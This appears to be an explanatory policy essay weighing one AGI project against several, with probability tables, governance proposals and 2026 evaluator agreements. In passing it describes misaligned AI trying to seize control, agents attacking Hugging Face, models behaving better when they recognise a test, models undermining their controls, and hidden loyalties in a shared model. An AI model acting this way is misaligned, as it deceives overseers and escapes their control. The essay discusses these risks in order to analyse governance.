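Defenders of having several projects reply that a single project can make a mistake that nobody outside it notices. It might rely on a safety test that misses the most dangerous behaviour, with no other developer looking for a better one. If one of several companies found convincing evidence that standard training produces misaligned AI, it could publish it and put pressure on the others. It might also find a reliable way to prevent the problem, although it would then have to share a commercially valuable secret.

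Suppose two out of five companies would learn how to build a safe AGI and three would not. If all five continue, the world gets two safe systems and three unsafe ones. If the government picks one company at random and closes the others, there is a 40 per cent chance that the only system is safe. Keeping all five is safer if one safe system is enough to protect everyone, but more dangerous if one unsafe system is enough to destroy everyone.

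The answer may therefore change as AI improves. While AI systems are too weak to kill everyone, a careful developer can help the others by proving that safer methods work. Once a misaligned system could design a weapon capable of killing everyone, a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

If foreign developers continue, closing American companies also removes fewer draws than the urn argument suggests, and it might prompt those developers to speed up. A single project would itself make several draws if it trained successive generations of models. California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control at that one company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether a single project would train fewer dangerous models.

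Companies that use similar data and training methods do not make fully separate draws either. The total risk from five companies is therefore lower than the urn argument implies. But if one company's system is unsafe, the others are more likely to be unsafe too, so they offer less protection against it.

### A case in which the answer flips

Suppose each project has a 10 per cent chance of producing a misaligned AI that tries to take control. With only one project, no comparable AI could oppose the misaligned one, so the chance of catastrophe is also 10 per cent. With five projects, the safe systems might contain a misaligned one, for example by detecting its attacks and repairing the weaknesses it exploits. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for different chances of containing each misaligned AI. In the fourth column, half of each project's risk comes from a flaw common to all five,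 which would leave no safe system to contain them.

| Chance of containment | One project | Five projects, independent flaws | Five projects, half the risk shared | Five projects, racing doubles each one's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% | 28% | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | 23% | 17% | 41% |
| 80% | 10% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.9% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| 95% | 10% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.9% |

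If flaws are independent, five projects are safer than one when the chance of containment exceeds about 79 per cent. If racing doubles each project's risk, the threshold rises to about 90 per cent. If the projects share half the risk, the threshold hardly changes, but the number of projects matters less. When containment is unlikely, five projects are then less dangerous than they would be with independent flaws, but even perfect containment cannot reduce the risk below 5 per cent.

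The threshold also depends on how a single project uses its freedom from competition. If it used the extra time to halve its risk, five projects with independent flaws would need about a 90 per cent chance of containment to match it.

Including the risk of a coup moves the threshold the other way. Suppose that, if no AI takes over, the chance that people permanently seize power is 10 per cent with a single project and 2 per cent with five. If a dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover, five projects with independent flaws are safer whenever the chance of containment exceeds about 63 per cent.

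People who find different rows of the table realistic disagree about the system's structure. Five projects form a series system without containment, but come closer to a parallel system, in which one safe AI is enough, if containment is very reliable. People who accept the same row can still disagree about probabilities, such as how much racing raises the risk or how likely a coup is. Better safety research could settle some of those disagreements, but it would not by itself show whether defence can keep up with attack.

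Nobody can yet measure the chance of containing AI systems much more capable than today's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not restrain one another, but they all came from OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence about whether another developer's models would have opposed them.

### Designs in between

Governments could separate powers that a full merger of AI projects would combine. For example, an organisation might train the most capable models without owning them, selling them or deciding when to release them.

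#### An international project

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes such a division in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the project with Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to the chip industry. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project unless it approved, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

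The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that kept the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need at least five other founders to agree in order to pass one.

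Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. If they bought all 23 per cent and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have about 68 per cent of the votes, just over two thirds. Only the second condition, that the other founders agree, would then stop it from deciding alone, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that condition out.

He also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover of the project. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Engineers would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, so at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock the weights.

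If spies had an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each founder's part, they would have about a 0.006 per cent chance of getting the six needed to unlock the weights. If each founder had a 10 per cent chance of losing or withholding its part, the project would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of being unable to unlock them. Giving every founder a full copy would make theft much more likely, and requiring all nine parts would make it much more likely that the project was locked out. But the project would have to unlock the weights to run the model, and a thief or a government might copy them then.

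MacAskill thinks an international AGI project would constrain the United States more than a purely American one would, and reduce racing more than regulated private companies would. He also expects it to be more bureaucratic than an American project and to concentrate power more than private companies do. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, according to a newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a fairly muted effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

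#### Open global investment

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. Under his open global investment model, people and governments around the world, including America's rivals, could buy shares in whatever AGI companies existed. The government would regulate these companies but make it as hard as possible for itself to seize them.

He points out that an American government project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership and influence. Wealthy Chinese or European investors with shares in an American company would profit from its success, so their governments might have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He expects this effect to be modest, because a country might still fear that the United States would restrict its access to the best AI.

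Spreading ownership does not necessarily spread control. In one example Bostrom gives, some shares carry one vote each while others, possibly reserved for founders and other important parties, carry 1,000. If 1 per cent of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1 per cent would control about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer voting rights to be widely spread too. Even then, poor people would have little influence unless governments, charities or pension funds held shares for them.

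#### One organisation for training, many for sales

Hadshar and Davidson suggest another design, in which one project does only the initial training and safety testing. It would have to let several private companies adapt and sell models nearly as good as its best. This would remove the domestic race to train larger models but keep competition over prices and services. The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or decide alone who got to use AI.

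However, all the companies would depend on the same underlying model. If that model had a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty, each company might pass it on to its customers, just as seed companies sold many brands of maize with the same weakness. The project would also have its newest model before anyone else, so it would still need outside supervision.

#### Several developers under common rules

Several developers could instead continue under a public body that had to approve the training of any much more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson do not count this as centralisation, because no organisation would have sole control of the technology. Some of their critics think that rules strict enough to prevent a race would in practice amount to centralisation.

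The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the two kinds of control carry different risks. A licensing body with no models of its own could not easily use AI to seize power. It could still approve a dangerous model by mistake, refuse a useful one or favour a company with good political connections.

| Design | Who trains the most capable models | Who could stop training | Shared weakness |
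|---|---|---|---|
| International project | Companies hired by one project | The project and its founding countries | A flaw in the project's methods |
| Open global investment | One company or several | The host government and the companies | With one company, a flaw in its methods |
| One trainer, many sellers | One restricted project | The project and its supervisors | A flaw in the underlying model |
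| Several licensed developers | Several companies | The licensing body | A bad decision by that body or a method all the companies use |

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They note that good versions of both depend heavily on the same government. A government too disorganised or corrupt to run one project well would probably regulate several badly, so competition between companies would not reliably make up for its failings.

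### Coordination without a merger

In 2026 American companies began to accept some common safeguards while remaining competitors. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access.

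Such evaluators are meant to catch mistakes that a developer misses in its own work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, as outsiders usually did, could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. And some dangers depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all its staff's use of a model.

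On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and many of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove certain information, such as customer data and model design details, but METR may describe the kind of information removed and dispute the reasons. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest level of access need Anthropic's permission to publish.

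On 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish what it learns.

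Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious concern might well stay silent.

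Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's explanation of its right to publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

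METR now works at both companies. Like the contractor Irregular, it could apply lessons from one at the other, but it could also repeat its oversights there, which is a reason for OpenAI to have several evaluators.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers more companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) calls it a voluntary, one-page agreement. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

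By early December the accord had produced deadlines but few visible results. The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

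These measures could expose a mistake that a company would otherwise miss or hide. Defenders of several projects claimed this as their main advantage over a single project. The measures do much less to address the urn argument. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw at one company can publish a warning, but the accord does not require that company's competitors to stop training while it fixes the flaw. Amodei's second step, coordinating the industry's pace, would address this directly. Until the companies agree to it or a government requires it, a developer that pauses alone still risks being overtaken. A single domestic project would face that risk only from rivals abroad.
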